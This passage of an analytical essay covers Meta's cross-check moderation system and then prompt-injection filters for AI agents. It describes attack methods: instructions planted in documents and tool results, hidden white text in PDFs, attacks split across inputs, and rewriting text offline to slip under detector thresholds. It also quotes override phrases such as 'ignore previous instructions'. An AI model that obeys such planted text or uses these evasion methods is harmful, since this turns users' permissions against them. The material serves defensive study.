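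Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, a request Clegg (2021) announced in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* followed in December 2022 and remains the most detailed outside account. Most of its figures come from Meta, which answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions fully, 11 partly and five not at all. Meta also refused to tell the Board who was on the lists.

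### How a flagged post moved through review

The list-based part of cross-check was called Early Response Secondary Review (ERSR) at the time. A listed account's post could go through up to five steps:

1. Software or a human reviewer decides that the post breaks a rule.
2. A regional team that knows the local language and context reviews it.
3. If that team agrees, the post goes to the Early Response Team, the first group that can order its removal.
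4. The Early Response Team may consult policy, legal and communications staff.
5. In rare cases, senior executives decide.

The post stays up during review, and the review ends as soon as any reviewer finds no violation. Cross-check therefore requires more evidence before a flag leads to removal, without changing the detector's threshold.

To see how much difference this can make, suppose that each reviewer recognises 90% of violating posts and mistakes 20% of harmless ones for violations, and that reviewers' errors are independent.

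| Rule for removing a flagged post | Violating posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers must both find a violation | 81% | 4% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 97% | 10% |

The second row resembles the shortest route to removal under ERSR. In reality, the two reviews aren't independent, because the Early Response Team lacks regional expertise and relies on the regional team's translations and notes. The third row is closer to Dynamic Multi Review, another Meta system, which sends some posts back to more reviewers and takes the majority view. A majority vote reduces both wrongful removals and misses, while ERSR reduces wrongful removals but increases misses.

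In 2021 Meta added General Secondary Review (GSR), which is open to any user's post. An algorithm ranks flagged posts by the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the penalty, the expected audience and the probability that the flag is wrong. The highest-ranked posts stay up while they wait for a reviewer, but the regional teams had to review listed accounts' posts first. If nobody reached a GSR post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. ERSR posts had no such time limit, so when there were too few reviewers, listed accounts' posts stayed up while other users' posts were taken down.

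A third mechanism, "technical corrections", blocks a particular penalty for a particular account without review. Meta told the Board that it applied about a thousand a day. Some exempt reputable publishers that the spam detector wrongly flags because they post so often, which is a reasonable fix for a known weakness in the detector. But Meta admitted that different teams had sometimes given the same account different exemptions, which together protected it from a wide range of penalties.

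### Who got onto the lists

Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* says Haugen's disclosures showed that the programme included millions of accounts. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, for October 2021. Those listed included politicians, government bodies, publishers, celebrities, human rights defenders and high-value advertisers.

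Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the cross-check list. Meta then restricted this to a designated group, but when the Board investigated, one person could still decide alone to add an account.

Some groups got onto the lists much more easily than others. A dedicated team made sure eligible government officials were enrolled, and businesses could qualify based on how much they spent or earned on Meta's apps. Meta had no comprehensive way to decide which journalists and human rights defenders to include and relied on staff who knew the local market. The Oversight Board worried that this would leave out the people most at risk of having their content wrongly removed.

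Meta also ranked accounts by how much trouble a mistake would cause inside the company. The "extremely high severity" tag meant that a complaint might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer.

The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through ERSR. That is roughly seven times as many reviewed posts per user as in the rest of the world. Meta also earned more per user there than in any other region.

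### The case for a second look

Meta's best argument starts with the fact that it tried to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. Even if 99% of these decisions were correct, a million a day would be wrong, and no company could have people carefully check every decision.

The mistakes also affect speech that most people would want to protect. Software and hurried reviewers may remove a journalist's report about a banned organisation, a post that repeats a racist insult to condemn it, or a photograph taken after breast cancer surgery. The Oversight Board had reversed such removals, including those of a post about breast cancer symptoms and a news outlet's report on the Taliban.

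Wrongly removing a post from an account with millions of followers affects all of them. If the post is from a government during a natural disaster, its removal could keep people from information they urgently need. Meta has enough staff to review only several thousand posts a day, so it makes sense to start with those where a mistake would do the most damage.

Some accounts also attract false reports. A government's supporters might organise hundreds of people to report a dissident's harmless posts. A report about that dissident is then weaker evidence of a violation than a report about someone else, so Meta has good reason to ask for more evidence before acting. This argument depends on how reliable the reports are, so it applies equally to a dissident with 200 followers.

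The Board agreed that Meta needed some way to catch wrongful removals. It objected mainly to who received the extra review and to what Meta did with their posts while that review was pending.

### A large audience raises both costs

The Brazilian footballer Neymar had more than 100 million followers when, according to the Journal, he posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. Dugan (2021) notes in *What Facebook is hiding from us* that Neymar denied doing anything wrong. The posts stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and an internal review found that people had viewed the video 56 million times.

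Because Neymar had an enormous audience, wrongly removing one of his posts would have disappointed many fans, but leaving this one up was also much more harmful.

Under the cost rule, Meta should remove a post when the probability that it is a violation reaches a threshold. That threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrongful removal and the harm of leaving up a violation. Suppose that for every thousand people who would have seen the post, a wrongful removal does 1 unit of harm and leaving up a violation does 4. For a post with a thousand viewers, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. For one with 50 million viewers, both harms are 50,000 times as large, so the threshold is still 20%.

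Better decisions matter more when a post has a larger audience, so Meta should be willing to put more resources into reviewing a celebrity's post than an ordinary user's, and should review it faster. A large audience is not by itself a reason to require more proof of a violation.

Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the audience. Intimate images can devastate the person shown even if few people see them, which is a reason for a lower threshold. There is reason for a higher one with an official's evacuation notice, because removing it by mistake might lead to deaths. These differences come mostly from the content, so a list of accounts captures them only crudely.

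A mistaken removal can bring Meta an angry call from a celebrity or advertiser, while the harm from a post left up falls largely on other people. Meta told the Board that for cross-checked posts it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of violating content, because of "the perception of censorship". A company that considers mainly the harm to itself will therefore choose a higher threshold for famous accounts, even if its users as a whole would be better off without one.

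A lighter check would be easier to defend if flags on listed accounts were usually wrong. Meta measured this with an "overturn rate", the share of cross-checked posts that reviewers eventually found harmless. For ERSR, the rate varied between 30% and 90% over about a year. At 90%, reviewing 1,000 flagged posts prevents 900 wrongful removals but leaves 100 violating posts up during the review. At 30%, it prevents 300 wrongful removals and leaves 700 violating posts up.

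GSR's overturn rate was steadier, at about 80% in February 2022 and 70% that spring. This is expected, since its algorithm is designed to find flags that are likely to be mistaken. But it suggests that Meta guaranteed review only to the group where extra review was less consistently useful.

The Board also saw no indication that an account's history of violations affected whether Meta put it on a list or kept it there. An important account could be listed even if it often broke the rules. The R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check*, a submission to the Board, argues that lists meant to protect prominent people from mistaken penalties often protected their abusive behaviour instead.

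### Posts left up while they waited

ERSR took more than five days on average to reach a final decision. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one review took 222 days. Meta said it had classed the slowest cases as low severity, but the Neymar posts show that serious cases could also be delayed.

Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views soon after they are published. If the number of new views halves every day, a post has had 29% of its eventual views after 12 hours and 97% after five days, so removing it after five days prevents only 3%. Meta's target for the regional team's review alone ranged from 12 hours for the most severe violations to five days for the least severe.

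The cost rule also applies to whether a flagged post stays up during review. When reviewers overturn 30% of flags, a flagged post has a 70% chance of being a violation. Hiding it until someone has looked does less expected harm unless wrongly hiding a post is more than 2.3 times as bad as wrongly leaving one up. When they overturn 90%, hiding is worthwhile only if leaving up a violation does at least nine times as much harm as wrongly hiding a post. Intimate images posted without consent could easily meet that standard, while repetitive advertising probably wouldn't. The best default depends on the type of violation, so Meta would need overturn rates for each type.

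### Different treatment for the same post

Listed users also had access to more lenient decisions. Some of Meta's rules have exceptions that only specialist staff can apply, such as one for newsworthy posts. ERSR guaranteed that nobody would remove a listed account's post before these staff had seen it. Of all posts that Meta identified as violating, only about one in 10,000 reached these staff through cross-check. Most users had little chance of getting the exceptions, even though Meta could say that the same rules applied to everyone.

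Penalties could also differ. Meta told the Board that the usual penalty for a post like Neymar's was to disable the account, but it had only removed the content. Meta later announced a deal for him to stream games on Facebook.

Nobody outside Meta can tell how common such leniency was. When the Board asked whether listed users received lighter penalties than other users, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data comparing the two groups. Meta also did not show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

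The overturn rate can't settle either question. If a reviewer wrongly clears a celebrity's post, the rate goes up and the mistake counts as a success. Most unlisted users also have no comparable figure, because Meta removes their posts without a second review. Appeals provide some evidence, but people who appeal are more likely to have a good case than those who don't.

Meta could make a better comparison by taking random samples of flagged posts from listed and unlisted accounts, hiding the account names and having the same reviewers apply all the rules and exceptions. If flags on listed accounts were wrong more often, that would support requiring more evidence before removing their posts. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because whether a post is newsworthy can depend on who wrote it. But it would be much more informative than the overturn rate, and it would take little work compared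 with Meta's 100 million enforcement attempts a day.

### The Board's remedies and Meta's reply

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023, according to an update to Clegg's announcement, Meta accepted 11 fully and 15 partly, rejected five and was still assessing one. The table shows some of the most important.

| Board's proposal | Accepted? | Meta's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business | Partly | Distinguish them where possible |
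| Publish the criteria for listing | Partly | Describe the categories in more detail, but keep the specific criteria private |
| Require a second employee to approve each listing | Partly | Rely on audits and quality checks instead |
| Delist accounts that often break the rules | Partly | Audit them sooner, but don't delist for violations alone |
| Hide or remove severe violations during review | Fully | Keep removing some of the most severe posts and explore other options |
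| Eliminate the review backlog | Fully | Clear it, and consider a time limit for listed accounts' posts |
| Publicly mark listed officials, businesses and media | No | None |
| Publish how many views violating posts got during review | No | Produce a more general annual report |

"Partly" sometimes meant Meta had rejected the main point. For example, it agreed with the aim of requiring a second approver but said the extra staff time would cost too much.

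Hiding severe violations probably matters most, because it works even if Meta lists the wrong people. Meta replied that it was already removing some "extremely high severity" content before review. The Board had reported only three months earlier that listed accounts' posts stayed up until all necessary reviews were complete, so this exception may have been narrow or new.

The disagreement about marking accounts is harder to settle. The Board wanted the public to see which powerful users had extra protection. Meta objected that a visible mark would attract hijackers, since a violating post from a protected account stays up longer. The Board recognised the danger but thought stronger account security could manage it. Secrecy gives limited protection, because an attacker can guess that a head of state or a famous footballer is on the list. If Meta hid severe violations at once, hijackers would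 have less to gain from a listed account, whether or not it was marked.

The Board also suggested using past overturn rates to decide how quickly to fall back on the original penalty and what to do with posts in the meantime. If reviewers nearly always confirmed a certain type of violation, Meta could act on it sooner. Meta agreed to study the rates but refused to base individual decisions on them, because that could create an assumption of guilt, for example against people who post in a particular language. Meta's concern about treating people according to their group is fair, but it also applies to a list that gives some accounts the benefit of the doubt before anyone has read the post.

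### Higher thresholds for everyone in 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed the step before cross-check. It said it would require "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing a post (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and would more often ask several reviewers to agree. Its automated systems would focus on severe violations, and Meta would act on less serious ones only if a user reported them.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts and other items every day in December 2024. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta said it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, partly by raising its detectors' thresholds.

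A higher threshold for everyone gives ordinary users some of the protection that Meta had reserved for listed accounts. It also leaves fewer flagged posts for cross-check to review. The Board made a related point in 2022, saying that Meta wouldn't need special lists to protect human rights if it moderated everyone's posts more accurately.

The results so far don't show that accuracy has improved. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the same share of removals are wrong, halving removals also halves mistakes. Meta reported that the amount of violating content stayed about the same in most areas, which would mean that the extra misses did little damage overall. But Meta measured this itself, and an average across billions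 of posts could hide serious harm to a few people.

Cross-check continued, and in April 2024 Meta renamed its list-based part Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. In its public description of the programme, last updated that November, Meta says that most cross-check reviews now come from the part open to any post and that users can ask to be left off the list, although Meta won't confirm whether they were ever on it. The description still uses the October 2021 count of listed accounts and gives no current review times, so in 2026 it helps little in judging whether Meta has cleared the backlog.

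## Prompt injection filters: user messages and third-party text

In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a free filter for AI applications, and advised developers to check outside documents more strictly than users' own messages. The source matters here because the same sentence can be an ordinary request in a user's message and an attack in a web page. Cross-check was different, since an intimate image posted without consent breaks Meta's rules whoever posts it.

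### How a document can give orders

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user by calling tools, such as a web search or an email program. The text a tool returns is called a tool result. A communications manager might reasonably ask an agent to announce a security breach on the company blog. But if the same request appears in a document that the manager asked the agent to summarise, the document's author may be trying to publish a false announcement through the manager's account. Microsoft's documentation for its own filter gives a very similar request as an example of an attack.

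This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in text that an AI model reads while doing a task for someone else. Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that an application joins the user's request and the outside text into a single sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way. Nothing in the model's design strictly separates instructions from data. An agent that obeys the document is a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare, because it uses the manager's permissions to carry out a stranger's instruction.

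A jailbreak is text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and it often comes from the user. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user is the adversary, from indirect injection, where the user is trusted but the content is not. A single trust level for "users" would therefore be misleading, because the same person can be untrusted for one kind of attack and trusted for the other.

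### Prompt Guard's two labels

Prompt Guard is small enough to run before every call to a larger model. It reads up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and sorts text into three categories, described in its documentation, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024). The "jailbreak" label covers open attempts to override a model's instructions, such as a demand to ignore them and reveal the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The "injection" label covers commands that seem out of place, such as a request to recommend one product over all others. All other text is labeled "benign."

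Meta advised developers to check users' messages for jailbreaks only and third-party text for both. If P is the probability that Prompt Guard gives to each label, one way to do this is:

user message: flag if P(jailbreak) > threshold

third-party text: flag if P(injection) + P(jailbreak) > threshold

Suppose the product request gets 70% for injection and 5% for jailbreak, and the threshold is 50%. The filter lets the request through if a user typed it and blocks it if it came from a web page. The threshold is the same for both sources, but the same text never scores lower as third-party text than as a user message, and can score higher, which has the same effect as a lower threshold.

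Meta gave two reasons for the difference. Third-party text shouldn't normally contain anything like a prompt, whereas users write prompts all the time and developers want to give them flexibility. Third-party text also carries the most risk, because an injection there can target the user.

First, the likelihood ratio in the cost rule can be much higher for documents than for user messages. Suppose that nearly every injected document contains a command addressed to an AI model, and that 1% of harmless documents and 90% of harmless user messages do too. Finding such a command multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100 in a document but hardly changes them in a user's message. Second, a missed attack can do more harm when it comes from a third party. A shopper who asks for a biased recommendation gets what she wanted, while a seller who hides the same request in a web page deceives her. Neither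 reason requires attacks to be common in third-party text.

Meta tested Prompt Guard on several sets of attacks and harmless text:

| Test | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks similar to the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections similar to the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks in English | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks in several languages | 91.5% | 5.3% |
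| Unfamiliar indirect injections, counting either label | 71.4% | 1.0% |

The check that Meta recommended for documents raised fewer false alarms on unfamiliar text than the jailbreak check did, but it missed 28.6% of attacks. The jailbreak check missed 2.5% in English and 8.5% in several languages. These tests used different attacks and different harmless text, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels, but they show that a nominally stricter rule can still miss more attacks. Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high, because if one document in 1,000 contained an injection, only about one flag in 15 would be correct.

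Prompt Guard detected far fewer attacks in an outside test. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) ran it on their own collection of attacks, and it caught only 12.8% of them at a false positive rate of about 1%. This isn't a fair comparison with Meta's 71.4%, because they used only the jailbreak label. They had noticed that Prompt Guard classified even "hello!" as an injection, and Meta's developers told them that the jailbreak label was closer to the researchers' own definition of prompt injection. A developer who followed Meta's advice would not run the injection check on a user's greeting, but would still run it on emails and support tickets, many of which also begin with a greeting.

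### Why Meta dropped the injection label

Prompt Guard 2, released in April 2025, has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta's developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, describes the removal of the injection label as a simplification. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on a set of security tools for agents, explains that the first version was meant to detect any attempt to divert a model from its goal. This caused too many false positives when the filter lacked information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. The new version detects only explicit jailbreak techniques, whether they come from a user or a tool.

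That explanation weakens Meta's earlier assumption that commands don't belong in third-party text. A user might ask an agent to follow the setup steps in a software guide or do what a colleague requested in an email. Gupta and Tembey mention AgentDyn, a benchmark on which defences also reject helpful instructions from outside sources. An instruction's source is useful evidence, but the filter may also need to know the task.

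In Meta's private test on English text, with the false positive rate held at 1%, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%. The area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was about 0.98 for both the first model and the larger new one, so it does not reflect the improvement at the strict thresholds that matter in practice.

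Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded runs of ten AI models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with attacks planted in tool results. They scanned both user messages and tool results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

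AlignmentCheck is a larger model that compares the agent's latest action with the user's original request. This supplies the context that the first Prompt Guard lacked, but it lowers the task completion rate by about five percentage points. The recorded runs included only one style of attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard 2 alone may not be enough against a wider range of attacks.

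Meta also changed the training data and method for Prompt Guard 2, so the better results don't prove that removing the label helped. A developer can still set a lower threshold for tool results than for user messages, but the filter will check both for the same explicit techniques.

### Microsoft's two shields

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which is unrelated to Jacob and colleagues' PromptShield, still has separate checks for user prompts and documents. The user prompt check looks for invented conversations, role-play, encoded text and attempts to change the system's rules. The document check looks for all of these, plus commands to steal data, commit fraud, spread malware or disable the model. Like the first Prompt Guard, Prompt Shields applies a broader definition of an attack to third-party text.

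Developers can set each check to block an attack or just record it. One example in the documentation blocks document attacks but only records those in user prompts. The document check can run on user input as well as on tool results, which helps when a user attaches a file.

Microsoft gives no error rates in its documentation. It suggests that developers who get too many false positives consider exempting trusted sources from the document check. That would remove the minimum check for those sources, whereas in Microsoft's email service a malware verdict overrides an allowlist. On the same page, Microsoft also suggests recording suspected attacks without blocking them. This is safer than an exemption because the developer at least has evidence if a trusted source starts sending injections.

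### Ranking instructions inside the model

A developer can train the model to give some sources more authority than others, instead of filtering text before the model reads it. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI, who called this an instruction hierarchy. Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 on conflicting instructions to rank the system prompt above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. The model obeyed higher-ranked instructions much more often, but it still made significant errors when the format changed.

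Anthropic relies on a similar ranking when it advises developers to put third-party text only in tool results, where its Claude models are trained to be sceptical of instructions. It also advises them to state what the text is and where it came from, for example that it is the body of an email from an unknown sender. It recommends enclosing the text in a structured data format, so that an attacker can't add a closing quotation mark and make the rest look like the developer's own words, and having a small model screen each tool result before it reaches the main model.

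The ranking can also lead a model to reject legitimate instructions. Anthropic warns developers not to put their own instructions in tool results, because Claude may treat that channel as untrusted and ignore the instructions or report them as an attack.

A label also works only to the extent that the model acts on it. Gupta and Tembey describe work by Ye and colleagues, who measured how strongly a model's internal activity represented injected text as user-written. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. The model seems to identify the source of text partly from how it is written, so an attacker can gain authority by imitating a user.

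*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building the ranks into the model, so that text with the lowest rank can't act as an instruction, whatever it contains. This doesn't require judging the content, because the application already tracks whether each piece of text came from the system prompt, the user or an outside source. But it may not have a record of who wrote each sentence inside a document.

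### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Over-defence occurs when a filter flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. For example, a filter might block a student's question about why attackers write "ignore previous instructions" because the question contains that phrase. The usual test for over-defence is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three such words.

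*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several general safety filters on NotInject. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. However, a filter that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score, so NotInject results mean little without a test on real attacks.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that adding a detector for reworded versions of known attacks raised an open-source filter's F1 score on one attack collection from 0.03 to 0.38. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The detector caused no new false positives on that collection's 56 harmless items, but it raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 0.9% to 3.8%.

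NotInject may make filters look better than they are, because a language model wrote its prompts around a list of trigger words. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) added harmless security-related prompts from public collections. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of them. This result suggests what a security analyst might experience, but it doesn't estimate the false positive rate in everyday use, because Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult.

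They then tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained. No setting kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest false positive rates they could reach averaged between 23% and 28%. Changing the threshold by source can't solve this, because these detectors' ROC curves are too low for this kind of text.

When Shire and Kim added harmless examples with attack-like wording to the training data, over-defence nearly disappeared on prompts written for the benchmark, but much of it remained on the public prompts. They also trained one detector five times with different random starting points, and the threshold chosen on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator with a separate threshold for each source would have to set all of them again after every retraining.

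### Tests on realistic tool results

Tool results often look nothing like the text in these tests, because many are short confirmations, lists or database records. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text an agent's filter would see. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. These runs used no AI model and contained no attacks, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then added attacks, repeated the same calls and labelled every result that changed as injected.

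The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo. Liu assumes that a task fails if the detector flags any of the task's harmless results. For the last three columns, Liu adjusted the threshold on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
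|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1, both labels | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

For Prompt Guard 1, Liu added the scores for the two labels together, as Meta advises for third-party text. At the default threshold, this stricter check would have stopped more than half of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. This fits Meta's explanation that the injection label caused too many false positives.

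False positives add up because agents read many tool results. The AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 results each. If a filter flags 30% of harmless results independently, the chance that it flags at least one in a task is 1 − 0.7^3.5, or about 71%. This is close to the 69% that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2. Even a 1% false positive rate would interrupt 63% of tasks that involve 100 tool results.

Detectors do best on text that resembles their training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and it led on that benchmark. It also gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a harmless message confirming a password change. Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on agent-style text, and it led on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no material from either benchmark in its training data.

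Giving a detector the user's request didn't reliably improve detection. Two general-purpose language models given the request caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors. Another detector, Sheltron, did worse when Liu supplied the request through an input its developers hadn't documented for this purpose.

The same detector can also have very different false positive rates on different sources. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of emails, 30.1% of AgentDojo results and 66.9% of τ-bench results. An operator would have to adjust the threshold for each source to keep the filter usable, and it might still miss most attacks. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless AgentDojo results, ProtectAI v2 caught only 0.5% of attacks, while flagging results at random at the same rate would catch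 about 1%.

### Separate thresholds for chat and documents

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of uniform and separate thresholds for user messages and third-party text using the same injection detector. Jacob and colleagues come closest. They divided their data into chat messages, which users send straight to a model, and application text, which combines a developer's instructions with data from elsewhere. They counted all chat as free of injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves. Then they set thresholds using only the application text and applied them to both.

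| Harmless application text flagged | Injections caught | Chat messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 1.61% |
| 0.5% | 89.2% | 1.03% |
| 0.1% | 65.6% | 0.18% |
| 0.05% | 53.7% | 0.06% |

We can use these figures to estimate what a source-dependent policy might gain. Suppose nine in ten requests to a model provider are chat. With the uniform threshold in the third row, the provider flags about 0.17% of harmless requests and catches 66% of injections. If it instead stops checking chat for injections and uses the threshold in the first row for application text, it flags 0.1% of harmless requests overall and catches 95% of injections.

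That gain depends on the assumption that chat contains no injections, so it is an upper bound. The policy also moves every false alarm to the applications, whose false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. And people paste emails and web pages into chat, so an exempted message could carry an injection past the filter.

Knowing the source can also help in choosing a detector. Jacob and colleagues trained a second version only on application text. At a false positive rate of 0.05% on that text, it caught 70.9% of injections, compared with 53.7% for the version trained on both kinds of text. At a 1% false positive rate, the difference was less than one percentage point. A specialised detector is therefore most useful to operators who can tolerate very few false alarms.

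### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used fixed attacks. Liu therefore describes the detection rates as upper bounds, because attacks designed to evade a particular detector would lower them. Munirathinam cites two studies of such attacks. Zhan and colleagues got past eight defences against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against twelve defences.

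Munirathinam also tested the detector for reworded attacks. It caught 19 of 20 at first, but none after an attacker who knew its internal rules rewrote them. In another test, one detector missed all 20 attacks, but a filter that combined several detectors caught them all. Those attacks were aimed at a single detector, so the result doesn't show how well the combination would do against an attacker trying to beat the whole filter.

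Anyone can download Prompt Guard and rewrite a message until it scores below a likely threshold without sending anything to the target, whereas terrorists had to probe CAPS at real checkpoints. Meta acknowledged the danger of such private testing when it released the first version of Prompt Guard. It still considered the filter worthwhile because less motivated attackers reuse well-known phrases and an attack has to get past both the filter and the model behind it.

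Attacks on a live system often fail, but each attempt takes little effort. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge whose data Microsoft released, participants adapted their attacks to an email assistant with several defences. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) counts a full success only if the email reached the assistant, got past the defence and caused exactly the intended action. About 0.8% of submissions fully succeeded in the first phase (roughly one in 120) and 0.3% in the second (roughly one in 300). Many entries were probably rough experiments, so a careful attacker might need fewer attempts.

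A lower threshold for third-party text should catch more of the attackers who reuse old phrases. It offers much less protection against attackers who can test their text against the filter in advance, so operators also need to restrict what an agent can do after reading third-party text.

A missed injection does no harm if the model ignores it, and some detectors are better than others at finding injections that work. Gupta and Tembey compared five methods that read a model's internal activity. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention has moved away from the user's request, was much better at recognising successful attacks than failed ones. PIShield, an existing detector trained to recognise that an injection is present, was better at recognising failed attacks. An operator who chose whichever detector caught more injections in total could therefore miss more of the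 successful ones.

### Documents with several authors

Lighter checks on user messages are harder to exploit than an airport lane with lighter screening, because a stranger can't normally type in the user's chat window. But a stranger's words can still get there through people and systems the operator trusts, such as when a user pastes in an email or a support worker copies a customer's complaint into an internal ticket.

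*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections partly by whether the system's policy labels their source as trusted, and includes attacks that arrive through trusted sources. An attacker can also split one attack across several inputs that the agent combines during its task. A filter that scores each input separately may flag none of them.

A document can still be unsafe after a person approves it. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a PDF with white text on a white background, which a model can read but a person can't see. A manager could approve that file without knowing the text was there.

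Extending the two-source example from the first section shows how much a few outside words can matter. Suppose 20% of a company's internal tickets quote a customer. If 1% of the quoting tickets and 0.01% of the others contain an attack, the overall base rate is about 0.21%, roughly twenty times the rate the company would expect from its own staff. With the same costs and score distributions as before, the best single threshold for the tickets falls from 3.30 to about 1.78. About 96% of the attacks are in the tickets that quote customers, so identifying those tickets and checking them separately would be better still.

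Software can separate the customer's text from the employee's if it stores the customer's message and the employee's notes in different fields. This is much harder once someone copies a sentence from one field to the other, just as a downloaded file can lose its Mark of the Web when someone moves it to a USB stick. If the system can't separate the authors, it can follow Biba's low-water-mark policy and give the whole document the trust level of its least trusted author. This is cautious, but in a company that works closely with clients, most shared documents might end up in the untrusted tier.

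*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from situations like these. Its attackers are vendors with access to a shared workspace, outside contributors to a software project, and buyers and sellers in a dispute, all of whom have a legitimate reason to write text that the agent reads. In one case, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's order record allows only $899.99.

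Zhang and colleagues define an injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, whatever the wording. The buyer's claim about the refund amount is an injection if the user has told the agent to take that amount from the order record. If the user only wants to know why the buyer is asking for a refund, the buyer is the right source, and a lie about the reason is misinformation, not an injection.

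Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average across five AI models. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text reduced this to 6.6%. It worked best on direct requests for a particular outcome, whose success rate fell from 15.0% to 2.4%, and much less well on false statements that contain no instruction. After attacks were rewritten to avoid a separate detector that saw only the item containing the attack, direct requests generally remained among the easiest to catch.

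A trust tier ranks the buyer's text the same for every purpose, but under Zhang and colleagues' definition, trust depends on the decision being made. The buyer is a good source for a delivery address but a poor one for the refund amount, even if both appear in the same message.

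## Agent memory: ranking stored text by its source

Prompt injection filters screen text when an agent first reads it, but many agents also save what they read and use it again days or weeks later. An operator can also use the source of saved text, by having the memory system keep untrusted text but rank it below trusted text when the agent looks something up.

### How an agent stores and retrieves text

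A language model starts each session with no record of earlier ones, so an agent needs a separate system to carry information over. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems. Before each task, each system searches its store for text related to the user's request and places what it finds in front of the request. After the agent does the task, the system saves a record of the session, including any tool results. Some systems have a language model pick out facts to save, while others link new notes to old ones or rewrite existing entries.

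The search usually matches text by meaning. A small model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. The system compares the user's question with everything in the store and returns the closest matches.

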